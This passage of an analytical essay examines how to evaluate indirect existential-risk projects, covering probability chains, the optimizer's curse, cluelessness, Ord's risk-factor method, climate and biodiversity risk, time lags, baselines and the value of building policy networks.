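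Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. The skill lies in dividing an argument into steps whose uncertainties are separate. If several steps share a common cause, that cause should be its own premise, such as "Trump is a very effective campaigner".

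Carlsmith's position seems right for indirect projects, but Yudkowsky's charge is a useful warning to critics, because the number of links depends partly on who counts them. A hostile reader could split even a direct project, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, into persuading each manufacturer, keeping the list of dangerous sequences up to date, spotting a dangerous order, and stopping the buyer from going elsewhere. Anyone comparing this project with a business-school report should describe both in similar detail. Another useful check is to merge two neighbouring links and estimate them as one. If the total changes much, the figures reflect how someone divided the chain.

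### Why impressive estimates for long chains should shrink

Even if a proposer avoids all of these mistakes, and their estimate for each link is as likely to be too high as too low, a funder who chooses the projects with the highest estimates will tend to find that they turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse. An estimate can be high because the project is good or because the error was in its favour, and choosing the highest estimates selects for both.

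For example, suppose three projects are worth zero, and their estimates are independent, normally distributed and right on average, with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate will average 0.85. With ten such projects, it will average about 1.54. The average gap between the highest estimate and that project's true value is smaller when the projects' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to some of their simulation figures did not change this result.

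Estimates for long chains are less reliable than estimates for short ones because each uncertain link adds error. The total error is easiest to work out on a logarithmic scale, where the links' effects are added rather than multiplied.

1. Let v be the natural logarithm of a project's true effect, measured as a multiple of the effect of a typical comparable project. Before seeing any estimate, the funder expects v to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². This is the prior.
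2. The proposer's estimate, also as a logarithm, is e = v + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ, with one error for each of the n links. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², their variances add up to nσ².
3. After seeing the estimate, the funder's best central guess for v is e × τ² / (τ² + nσ²).

The fraction is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. It gets smaller as the chain gets longer, which moves the estimate closer to the effect of a typical project.

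Let the prior standard deviation be 1, so that about two thirds of comparable projects have between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical effect. Let the error at each link have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of about 1.6. Suppose the proposers of a one-link project and a four-link project both claim ten times the typical effect. For the one-link project, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the corrected estimate is 10^0.8, or about 6.3 times the typical effect. For the four-link project, the fraction is 1/2, and the corrected estimate is 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times the typical effect. The four-link project would need a raw estimate of about 40 times the typical effect to match the one-link project.

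The same figures show why long chains may be overrepresented among impressive proposals. If one-link and four-link projects are equally good on the whole, about 2% of the one-link projects and about 5% of the four-link projects will get an estimate of ten or more. Only about 1% of each group has an effect that large.

How far the estimate shrinks depends on several assumptions. The table keeps both raw estimates at ten and changes one assumption at a time.

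| Assumption | One-link project | Four-link project | Raw estimate the four-link project needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, using the median | 6.3 | 3.2 | 40 |
| Using the mean instead of the median | 7.0 | 4.1 | 29 |
| Errors at different links have a correlation of 0.5 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 630 |
| Prior standard deviation of 2 instead of 1 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 15 |

A funder who wants to do the most good on average should use the mean effect rather than the median. Long chains look better by the mean, because a very uncertain project has some chance of an unusually large effect, which raises the mean more than the median. Even so, their estimated effect remains lower than that of shorter chains.

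Correlated errors make a much bigger difference, and they are probably common, because the same optimistic person often estimates every link. If that person overrates the influence of reports in general, the errors compound instead of partly cancelling. Correlated errors are different from dependence between the links themselves. The ministry's four decisions can depend on each other even if the proposer estimates all of them perfectly.

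*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that shrinking the estimates no longer protects against disappointment if the prior is wrong. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), a statistics paper about experiments, says that Bayesian estimates are arguably especially sensitive to the prior when they are based on selected results. Statisticians can sometimes learn the prior from a large batch of similar cases, but funders of existential-risk projects have few measured outcomes to learn from. The example also gives both projects the same prior, but if indirect projects usually achieve less, as the critic in the 2019 exchange believed, the long chain's estimate should shrink towards a lower value.

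A long chain with good evidence at each step can deserve more trust than a short one that rests on a guess. For example, four links with an error of 0.2 each have a combined variance of 0.16, less than the 0.25 of a single link with an error of 0.5.

### Links that might make things worse

Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the calculation above assumes that every project does at least some good. That is often doubtful for an indirect project. A centre that briefs a government on engineered diseases might persuade it to tighten laboratory rules, or might interest its military in using such diseases as weapons.

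If a link passes on a benefit with probability p and otherwise passes on an equally large harm, its average multiplier is 2p − 1. At p = 0.6 the link passes on a fifth of the benefit on average, but at p = 0.4 it produces a net harm of the same size. Few people could say with confidence which figure is right for the government briefing, yet whether the project is worth funding depends on it, however good the estimates for the other links are.

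The philosopher Hilary Greaves analyses this kind of uncertainty in *Cluelessness* (2016). She starts with a case where she thinks it is harmless. Helping an old lady across the road will change who meets whom, which children people conceive, and so on for centuries. These effects are unlikely to actually cancel out, and may be far larger than the benefit to the old lady. But beforehand, there is no reason to think that helping is more likely than not helping to lead to any particular disaster. The two possibilities deserve equal probability, so they cancel in the expected value.

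Her harder case is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Foreign funding of health services might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. The reasons on each side differ in kind, and there is no agreed way of weighing them. Greaves argues that it would be a mistake to set the probability at 50% because the arguments are inconclusive, since the two sides are not symmetrical. She calls this "complex" cluelessness.

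She considers the idea that people in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Applied to the briefing, the range might run from 0.4 to 0.6, so the project would look good at one end and harmful at the other. Different decision rules then give different advice:

- On the liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better across the whole range. The centre may give the briefing or not, as it likes.
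- On the restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better anywhere in the range. Neither briefing nor staying silent passes.
- On the third, which philosophers call supervaluational, it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible.

Greaves finds that the liberal rule doesn't explain why such choices feel much more troubling than choices between two equally good options. She also admits that the ordinary view may be right, which is that a rational person should settle on a probability and act on it.

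*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note on Greaves's paper, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If that is right, the problem also affects direct projects, because their remote side effects cancel out less neatly. Greaves's own example is already a reason not to treat this as an objection to indirect work alone, since handing out bednets is about as direct as charity gets.

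In practice, though, an unknown sign in the middle of an indirect project puts the intended benefit itself in doubt, whereas DNA screening has a fairly clear intended benefit and its doubtful effects are mostly side effects. A proposer should therefore ask whether each link could work backwards, and look for evidence on that before refining any other figure. If the centre can't find any, it may be able to change the project so that it no longer depends on the link, for instance by briefing the regulator of laboratories instead of the whole government.

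### One long calculation or several lines of argument

Even a careful calculation may leave out something important. This is a central argument of *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Sequence thinking means combining one's best guesses about every question in a single model and accepting its conclusion. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several angles, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limiting the influence of any angle that is very uncertain.

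Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker discounts the space charity's estimate by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75%, 80% and 95% for other reasons. Together these discounts divide the estimate by 8,000. The space charity still wins, because the assumed value of colonising space is so large. The cluster thinker counts the calculation as one weak point in the space charity's favour, but chooses the vaccination charity because it has better evidence, a stronger organisation and a better record among similar charities.

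He worries most about missing or badly estimated steps. The economist Robin Hanson once listed ten propositions that together supported signing up for cryonics, and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. If one of them should have been given a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had missed a condition that unlikely, his result would be completely wrong.

Yudkowsky fears that a list of stages will make things look too unlikely, while Karnofsky fears that it will make a plan look too likely to succeed. The estimate can come out too low if the writer gives middling guesses for the stages or forgets other routes to the outcome, and too high if the writer forgets necessary conditions. Karnofsky's worry is probably more important for indirect projects, since the person writing the list usually wants the project to go ahead. Yudkowsky's warning deserves more weight when a critic writes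 the list.

Karnofsky supports cluster thinking by observing that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let one dominate. He quotes Nate Silver on this point. Silver's six-stage Trump forecast became Yudkowsky's standard example of what not to do, which is consistent with Silver's advice because the forecast relied on one model of the kind that the advice would balance with others.

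Cluster thinking has its own weaknesses. The angles may not be independent. If the experts like a project because they have read the proposer's calculation, their opinion adds little to that calculation. Karnofsky also admits that the method is hard to describe and to argue with. Finally, the case for working on existential risk depends heavily on large but uncertain stakes, and cluster thinking limits the weight of such stakes, so a strict cluster thinker might never have funded the field.

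That objection matters less when a funder has decided to reduce existential risk and is choosing between projects. Both projects then have the same enormous stakes, so the funder has to judge which is more likely to affect the outcome. That judgment should draw on the calculation for a four-link project, the results of similar projects, and the predictions of people who know the intended audience. The shrinkage formula does part of this by giving less weight to a noisy estimate and more to the record of comparable projects, if such a record exists.

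Writing the calculation down is still useful. Karnofsky observes that people who rely on sequence thinking often ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject, but eventually understand it more deeply than cluster thinkers do. A centre that records its estimate for each link can find out later which one was wrong. It can learn much less from a record that several considerations seemed favourable.

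### When a number helps

A number is most useful when it can change the decision, or when it lets two people find out exactly where they disagree. Carlsmith said that he gave figures for this second reason, while asking readers to hold them very lightly. These rules follow for anyone estimating an indirect project:

- Use counts where they exist. If an official body has published its responses to past submissions, the share it acted on is a better starting point than a guess about the next one.
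- Give each link a low and a high figure. Four links that each lie between 0.2 and 0.5 have a product between 0.16% and 6.25%, a range of almost 40 to 1. If the project loses to the alternative even with all the high figures, the estimate has settled the question. If it wins with the high figures and loses with the low ones, reporting a single number in the middle hides the guess.
- Check which link the answer depends on. When a plausible change to one figure reverses the decision, and nobody has evidence for that figure, the proposer should report the missing evidence as the main result.
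- Don't calculate an overall effect while the direction of an important link is unknown. An average of a possible large benefit and a possible large harm can look like a harmless small number.
- Be suspicious when the size of the stakes does all the work. If multiplying by the value of the whole future would make any project with a 1-in-a-million chance look excellent, the calculation can't help a funder choose between them.
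- Have someone with no stake in the project estimate the links separately, before seeing the proposer's figures. If their answers differ widely, averaging them won't make the estimate reliable.
- Decide in advance what result would be good enough, as Kaufman did with cryonics. Otherwise it is easy to keep adjusting the links until the project passes.

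## Comparing an indirect project with direct work

A funder who has estimated the effect of an indirect project also needs to estimate what the same people and money would achieve otherwise. That estimate depends largely on whether existential risk is concentrated in a few hazards or spread over the many conditions that make societies fragile, a question a commenter put to CSER in 2019. Nobody has settled it, but Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) offered a way to measure both kinds of contribution in the same units.

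### Measuring a risk factor

Ord compares the world as it is with a world in which the risk factor is as low as it could be. If X is an existential catastrophe during the next hundred years, then:

contribution of a factor = P(X, with the factor at its present level) − P(X, with the factor at its minimum)

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord imagined pressing a button that rules out war between great powers, and asked how much safer the century would become. He guessed that about a tenth of the total existential risk would disappear. Since he puts the total at one in six, the threat of such a war contributes about one in 60. That is far more than asteroids contribute, although he thought effective altruists were readier to see an asteroid researcher as one of their own than someone working on relations between China and America.

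A small example shows how to get from a factor to a project. Its figures are illustrative, but they agree with Ord's totals.

1. Suppose the great powers have a one-in-three chance of going to war this century, and the chance of an existential catastrophe is 20% if they do and 15% if they don't.
2. The total risk is then ⅓ × 20% + ⅔ × 15%, or 16.7%, which is Ord's one in six. With no chance of war it would be 15%. War contributes the difference, about 1.7 percentage points, or one in 60.
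3. A peace project that cuts the chance of war by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.01 × 5 percentage points. That is 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000.
4. If the project has a one-in-1,000 chance of achieving this and otherwise does nothing, its expected effect is one in 2 million.

The project's effect is more than 30,000 times smaller than the contribution of war. Readers can easily confuse the two figures when a proposal spends two pages on the dangers of war and one paragraph on its own activities.

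The method can mislead in three ways. First, the probabilities might reflect what tends to accompany a factor rather than what would happen if somebody changed it. For example, hostile governments might both fight each other and neglect AI safety, and preventing the war would not end the neglect. Second, the contributions of different factors overlap, so they can add up to more than the total risk. If peace would make engineered diseases less likely, some of the same risk counts towards both war and disease. Third, halving a factor may not halve its contribution. Most of the danger might come from the last and worst stage of a crisis, which a project to improve cultural exchange would hardly affect.

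The larger difficulty is that nobody has observed either probability in Ord's formula. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes on the part of the book that introduces the method, asks how anyone could estimate a causal effect on an event with little or no precedent. *A critique of The Precipice* adds that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. Its four writers disagreed about whether rough probabilities are better than none. Ord's figures are best treated as orders of magnitude. They can support a claim that one factor matters a hundred times more than another, but not a claim that it matters twice as much.

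### The case for breadth

In his doctoral thesis, Beckstead (2013) wrote that promising ways to improve the course of the future "may be highly indirect". He was discussing small, lasting changes in values and institutions. Their effects are so hard to foresee that he saw little use in guessing at specific ones. For existential risk, by contrast, he thought it might be reasonable to ask in detail which specific risks are largest and how best to reduce them. The passage therefore supports indirect work on how good the future will be more than indirect work against catastrophe.

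*Broad vs. narrow interventions*, on the EA Forum, separates two meanings of "broad", the word Beckstead contrasted with "targeted". A project can be broad because many steps lie between it and its effect, or because it can have its effect through many paths. Promoting peace is broad in both senses. A store of food that could feed people through a long volcanic winter has few steps but several paths, since it would also help after a nuclear war or an asteroid strike. The business-school rankings report had many steps and only one or two paths, so it had the main drawback of indirect work without the main benefit of breadth, which is that some paths may succeed when others fail. A proposer who appeals to breadth should be able to list the paths and show that they don't all depend on the same doubtful early step.

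The historical argument for breadth rests on what a well-meaning person could have done centuries ago. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants future people to use them well. He would do better to become a teacher than to design a telephone. The essayist Gwern Branwen imagines someone in England in the same year who decides that preventing the end of the world is the most important task, and devotes his life to studying the Devil. He would have done more through ordinary work and investment, which would have added a little to the growth that eventually paid for vaccines and space programmes.

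Ord's reply, also summarised on the EA Forum, is that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century. The man in 1500 could not identify the hazards that would matter, but a biologist today can name techniques that make a virus more dangerous. That seems right. The example is also weak because the growth that paid for vaccines also paid for nuclear weapons, so someone who sped it up in 1500 may not have lowered existential risk at all.

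Researchers influenced by disaster studies argue that a list of hazards leaves out much of what makes a catastrophe possible. This is a better argument, and it doesn't depend on what anyone could have known in 1500. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, introduces a collection of papers from CSER's first conference, several of which object to the field's focus on sudden, spectacular events. In that collection, Liu, Lauta and Maas write about "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation declines slowly through many connected failures. They divide a risk into the hazard that does harm, the vulnerability that lets it do harm, and the exposure that puts people in its way.

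The difference matters when researchers look for ways to reduce the risk. Governments and companies can't stop a volcano from erupting, but they can change what they place near it. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, describe a study that mapped active volcanoes alongside the places where the world's manufacturing and transport are most easily disrupted. Even a fairly weak eruption in the wrong place could cause global harm, which researchers would miss if they ranked volcanoes only by the force of their eruptions.

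In another paper from the collection, Avin and colleagues sort catastrophes by the critical system that fails, how the harm spreads globally, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. This can reveal measures that work against several hazards. For example, a crop disease and a volcanic winter are very different hazards, but both damage the food supply, so an emergency food plan could help with either.

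In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) go further and argue that the field's usual methods are unfit for its subject. In the summary of the version published in 2024, they object to "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment", which they say keep the field away from the best practice in disaster research and climate science. Beard and Hobson, who are often asked what we should worry about most, are similarly wary of the question. They compare it to the story of Noah, who survived because he knew exactly which disaster was coming.

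The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive AI catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system taking control, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, AI gradually weakens economies, political institutions and trust in information, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. If she is right, a project on disinformation could be relevant to existential risk even if no single false story could threaten humanity.

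These researchers have good reasons to look beyond a list of hazards, but showing that a route to catastrophe exists doesn't establish how likely it is. A diagram linking crop failure to unrest, unrest to the fall of governments, and their fall to war would look the same whether the chance of catastrophe by that route was one in 50 or one in 50 million.

### The case for concentration

Ord's risk estimates in *The Precipice* differ by as much as a factor of 1,000. He gives AI that does not share human aims a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance. He puts nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural hazards together at about 1 in 10,000. AI and engineered pandemics account for roughly 70% of the sum of all his estimates.

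If those figures are roughly right, a centre needs a strong reason to work on anything else. For AI and climate change to be equally dangerous, Ord's estimate for AI would have to be ten times too high and his estimate for climate change ten times too low. Errors that large are possible, since the estimates are judgements, not measurements, but a proposer can't assume that the errors favour their project.

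Ord's list also supports some broad work. He puts the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at one in 30, the same as the risk from engineered pandemics. No one can design a targeted project against an unknown hazard, so general resilience is one of the few options for this part of the risk. *A critique of The Precipice* argues for protecting the systems, including food, water, medicine, energy and stored knowledge, that people would need to survive and recover from almost any disaster. Many such projects would be fairly direct, however. For example, building a reserve of medicines has fewer uncertain steps than changing what managers learn in the hope of a more stable world.

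The main objection to breadth is that almost every serious social problem is a risk factor to some degree. Bad schools, corruption and loneliness all make a society somewhat worse at making decisions, and decisions affect existential risk. If that link is enough to justify a project, the field has no grounds for rejecting work on almost any serious social problem.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said he valued the idea of risk factors because he feared the field would be too insular without it. But he also called it a "dangerous observation", because people might use it to justify general work on things that everybody already considers important. A risk factor may be small, or it may be large but depend on so many things that one project hardly changes it. There may also be no way to work on it that is as well targeted as work on a particular hazard.

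Ord's interviewers also suggested that people may use the idea of risk factors to defend whatever they already wanted to work on. This is hard to test in a particular case, and Ord was rightly reluctant to settle arguments by accusing people of bias. A fairer safeguard is to ask every proposer how much their factor contributes to existential risk and by what route. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord expected only a few risk factors to be important. If he is right, most proposers should find the question difficult to answer.

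The size of the other hazard in the route matters a great deal. Two independent disasters that each have a one-in-100 chance have only a one-in-10,000 chance of striking together, though people often worry about such pairs. Suppose extreme warming has a one-in-20 chance and would make a natural pandemic ten times more likely to end civilisation. Ord puts the ordinary risk from natural pandemics at one in 10,000, so the warming adds less than one in 20,000 to that risk. A factor that made the danger from AI 1% worse would add about 20 times as much.

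Someone can accept that war, distrust or hunger makes societies fragile and still ask which hazard that fragility would make worse. If it is AI or an engineered disease, fragility could be important even though existential risk is concentrated in a few hazards. If the project's proposer can't name a hazard, they are claiming that fragile societies might collapse permanently on their own, which needs separate evidence.

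### Climate change

Climate change is the most useful test because people who all want to prevent existential catastrophe disagree about it by a factor of hundreds.

When his book came out, Ord put the direct existential risk from climate change at about one in 1,000 this century, mostly because climate models might have missed something. No specific mechanism convinced him. He had looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming, and large areas still seemed habitable, although he stressed that such warming would be terrible. He told 80,000 Hours that scientists didn't think of nuclear winter until the early 1980s, almost 40 years after the first nuclear weapons. People who already feared that those weapons could end humanity were not foolish, even though no one yet knew how it could happen.

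He guessed that climate change, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to existential risk. He thought the most plausible route was that ordinary levels of warming would strain governments and international relations, making AI and engineered pandemics harder to manage. He puts the combined existential risk from those two hazards at about 13%, so climate change would produce his range if it made them between 1% and 8% more dangerous. That is a modest claim, but nobody has measured the effect.

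The news about extreme climate outcomes has mostly been reassuring since then. Ord explains in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave almost four years later, that emissions are heading for a path between the two lowest of the four standard scenarios, well below the worst one, on which many of the direst predictions relied. Climate scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential risk came from the chance that the climate would respond more strongly than expected, so the narrower range lowers that risk even though its midpoint has hardly moved.

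John Halstead, who has studied climate change from a longtermist point of view, is more sceptical than Ord. In an earlier paper on geoengineering, which Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh discuss, he noted that warming above 6°C would be far outside our species' experience. By 2022 he thought the chance of such warming under current policies was well below 1%. His best guess for the indirect risk, including wars that climate change might help to cause, was about one in 100,000, and he struggled to get his estimate above one in 1,000.

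Researchers at CSER have been more worried than either of them, as Ord acknowledged, largely because they think climate change could lead to the collapse of civilisation. Beard and Hobson include a paper by Richards, Lupton and Allwood that reviews the published evidence and maps how warming could cause food shortages that lead to the collapse of societies. The map improves on a vague claim that everything is connected, because other researchers can test each connection. But a society can collapse without humanity losing its long-term potential, so it is still unclear whether such a collapse would lead to an existential catastrophe.

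The disagreement greatly affects the comparison with direct work. If a project would reduce the danger of engineered pandemics by a millionth, a climate project that did as much good would have to reduce climate change's indirect contribution by about three millionths at the top of Ord's range, and by about 33 millionths at the bottom. On Halstead's best guess, the climate project's proportional reduction would have to be more than 3,000 times as large as the pandemic project's.

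Much of the gap is about how much a warmer climate would change the behaviour of powerful states. Halstead thought it could do so mainly by damaging farming, which might cause civil wars and then wars between countries. So far, climate has contributed less to civil wars than poverty and weak government, and researchers have studied its effect on wars between countries much less. Anyone who accepts this causal chain also has reason to consider working on one of its later steps. If the fear is a war between India and Pakistan, working on relations between the two countries avoids several uncertain steps.

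A centre may still have an unusually good opportunity for an indirect project. When a listener asked whether the popularity of climate policy was itself a reason to work on it, Ord accepted that opportunities might be improving. That could justify a one-off project, such as advising on a law that is about to pass, but it would not justify a permanent climate programme.

### Biodiversity loss

The case for biodiversity loss as an existential risk depends even more on unknowns. Kareiva and Carranza argued that the greatest environmental source of existential risk is our ignorance of how human and natural systems interact. They worried that feedbacks could amplify a small disturbance in surprising ways. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh connect this with research on past mass extinctions, which suggests that ecosystems had already lost resilience before an asteroid or a series of eruptions destroyed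 them.

That is a reasonable analogy for ecosystems, but people can trade, store food and change what they grow. Species loss would probably have to disrupt the food supply to cause human extinction or permanent collapse. Wheat, rice and maize don't need insects to pollinate them, so a collapse of pollinators would badly harm diets and livelihoods but would not remove the staple crops. A proposer would need to describe a loss that affects those crops in many regions at once and that farmers could not adapt to in time. Halstead considered this and thought the risk minimal.

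Research is more valuable when we know little. If a two-year study could show whether several major food regions might fail together, the answer might change where the field puts its effort. This argument supports studying dangerous feedbacks, but not conservation in general. Protecting a rare orchid may be well worth doing, but it would teach us almost nothing about the stability of the world's food supply.

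Haydn defended CSER's work in 2019 by arguing that sudden ecological shifts deserved study as a possible risk factor. That argument was therefore a good reason to find out how large the factor is, but not yet a reason to treat progress on biodiversity as progress against existential risk.

### Time lag

A project can't reduce risk that has passed before the project takes effect. If a risk is spread evenly over T years and the project takes L years to have an effect, it can affect (T − L) / T of the risk. With a lag of eight years, that is 20% of a risk spread over ten years and 84% of a risk spread over 50.

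This matters most for AI, because forecasters disagree widely about when the most dangerous systems will arrive. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. That is a demanding standard, which explains part of the gap. Even so, an eight-year project started in 2026 would finish after the first date and 16 years before the second.

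The table shows how much of the risk from AI each of three projects could affect if that risk were spread over the next ten years or over the next 50. The last column treats the two possibilities as equally likely.

| Time lag | Risk spread over 10 years | Risk spread over 50 years | Equal chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 80% | 96% | 88% |
| 8 years | 20% | 84% | 52% |
| 20 years | 0% | 60% | 30% |

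Someone who is sure that the next ten years are decisive should reject the 20-year project, while someone who is unsure should value it at about a third of the two-year project, all else equal. That is a large discount, but uncertainty about the steps in a long causal chain can easily reduce a project's value by more.

All of the 20-year project's value comes from the world where AI develops slowly, so its designers should plan for that world. They should also expect more competition, because other people would have had decades to work on the same problem. Direct work in the next few years may be more neglected, and AI may be more dangerous if it arrives early, because there would be less time to prepare. If total risk were twice as high on the ten-year view as on the 50-year view, the share for the eight-year project would fall from 52% to about 41%.

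Slow work is easier to justify for hazards that persist. The chance of nuclear war does not depend on one technology arriving in a particular decade, and Ord thinks that chance has risen. He pointed to the invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn, and experts were leaving for other careers. Training their replacements would take years, but if the danger lasts for 50 years, a training programme that takes ten years to have an effect can still affect the risk in the remaining 40.

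How long a project's effect lasts matters as well as how soon it starts. A quick measure that starts working after two years but lapses after another five affects only 10% of a risk spread evenly over 50 years. A reform that takes eight years and then lasts can affect 84%. A funder should therefore compare how long the effects will last before choosing the faster project.

Advanced AI could also change the prospects for slow projects on other hazards. For example, it might make clean energy much cheaper or give more people access to new weapons. Nobody knows which way most of these changes would go, so a plan that depends on the 2050s resembling today deserves some further discount.

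### Choosing the direct alternative

The right baseline for an indirect project is the best direct project that the same people and money could support. Almost any harmless activity looks worthwhile when compared with doing nothing. The best project anywhere in the world is an unfair baseline because the people involved may not have the skills for it. An ecologist, for example, can't retrain as an AI engineer in a month.

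The best direct project also doesn't always address the largest risk. *A critique of The Precipice* faults Ord for estimating the size of each risk but making little attempt to estimate how easily people could reduce it. The critics suspect that biological risks are easier to work on than AI, since many of the remaining biological problems concern engineering and regulation. Ord's figures make AI three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, but a grant should still go to pandemics if it would reduce that risk by four times the percentage by which it would reduce AI risk.

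The comparison also depends on how crowded each kind of work already is. According to the EA Forum, Ord argues that broad efforts receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones, so even people who disagree about their merits should favour targeted work. This is a strong argument against contributing to education or economic growth in general, but a weaker one against an indirect project in a neglected corner of a large field. Thousands of people already work on preventing war, as 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* acknowledges, but few of them understand both geopolitics and the risks from advanced AI. Training people to understand both is still indirect, but it addresses a large hazard much more directly than general work for peace does.

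The comparison should count only what the indirect project takes away from direct work:

net effect = effect of the indirect project − effect of the direct work that its movable money and staff time would otherwise support

Suppose a foundation offers a centre £300,000 that it may spend only on biodiversity. The project would reduce existential risk by an expected four units on some scale and would take a year of a senior researcher's time. She would otherwise spend that year on a biosecurity project with an expected reduction of ten units. The grant takes no money from direct work, because the foundation would never have funded biosecurity, but accepting it still means six units less risk reduction overall. If the centre can use the grant to hire an ecologist, so that the senior researcher gives only two months, the loss of direct work falls to about 1.7 units and the project is worth doing,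 with a net gain of about 2.3.

The result of the comparison depends on which money and staff can't be moved to direct work, and a centre that wants the grant has a reason to overstate how much is restricted. A funder may have restricted the money because nobody proposed anything else, and a researcher hired for a biodiversity project may turn out to be good at modelling food shortages after a nuclear war. The centre should ask both before treating the restrictions as fixed. It should also count the director's attention, which almost every direct project needs but grant budgets rarely include.

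## Testing the claim that a project builds useful networks

A project that compares poorly with direct work may still leave a centre with contacts that help it later. Ó hÉigeartaigh made this argument in the discussion of CSER's 2019 update, saying that Dasgupta's biodiversity review "establishes useful links" between government and people who study existential risk. Such claims are hard to judge because a contact made this year may matter in ten years or never. The claim that good work on accepted subjects improves a centre's standing is separate and needs its own evidence.

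### Research as a source of assets

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) sets out a simple model of how research can have an effect even if nobody uses its findings. Research first produces "assets", which later help AI researchers, chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state to make an important decision well. The assets include technical solutions, but also competent advisers, ties between those advisers and people in power, and a shared view of which risks are serious.

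Dafoe, a political scientist who then led a centre for AI governance at Oxford, contrasted this with the "product model", under which research is valuable for its written answers to specific questions. The product model suits work like vaccine development, where everyone knows what a useful result would look like. He thought it badly undervalued research on AI governance, and estimated that perhaps 80% of that research's value came from assets other than the written results.

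Dafoe's main reason was that nobody can write a plan for the international control of AI many years ahead and expect it to fit the circumstances. He drew a comparison with the control of nuclear weapons. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and their political consequences, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard to see early that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried to agree on control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on things that Wells couldn't have known, such as espionage, the technical details of making a bomb, and the personalities of the negotiators. Dafoe concluded that the field needs experts who can adapt what they know and are trusted by people "in the room".

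The example supports preparation, but it also shows that access can achieve little. Few scientists have had better access to a government than Robert Oppenheimer. He helped produce the most serious plan for control, but it still failed. Dafoe himself says that General Groves almost stopped the plan and that Bernard Baruch, who had to present it, distorted it.

The 80% figure is Dafoe's judgement about one young field he worked in. Even if it is right on average, it doesn't show that any particular project builds anything. Dafoe also thought that aiming for good research might still be the best way to get the other assets, much as governments award science grants on merit even though they partly want to train people. So a proposer can't use his model to excuse a weak report. A project with poor findings will probably also attract fewer able people and less interest from officials.

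### What makes a contact useful

For a contact to reduce a risk, at least three things must be true:

- The contact has, or later gets, a say in a decision that affects the risk. Officials change posts, so it matters whether the tie is to a person or to an office.
- The decision comes while the tie still exists, and the contact is willing to hear advice about it.
- The centre supplies information or an argument that would not have reached the contact in time from somebody else.

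Attendance is a poor guide to an event's value. Suppose a centre holds a workshop for 40 officials. One in ten will later have a say in a relevant decision, a quarter of those will still know the centre well enough to ask for advice, and there is an 80% chance that another adviser would have told them the same thing. On average, the workshop leads to 40 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.2, occasions on which the centre adds something, assuming its advice is good. A centre that got to know two people already in the right posts, each with an even chance of asking for advice, would do equally well (2 × 0.5 × 0.2).

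### The Pugwash conferences

The strongest historical case for building contacts is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes the first conference, in 1957, as opening a rare channel between scientists from East and West. Pugwash later became a forum for unofficial diplomacy about nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

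In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista argued that such groups had changed Soviet policy, though many observers thought their influence on the Cold War was negligible. Abrams (2001), in a review also titled *Unarmed Forces*, lists the main decisions that Evangelista examined: the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests in 1985. In a later lecture, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), Evangelista also counted the withdrawal of some nuclear missiles and of Soviet troops from Europe among the movement's full or partial successes.

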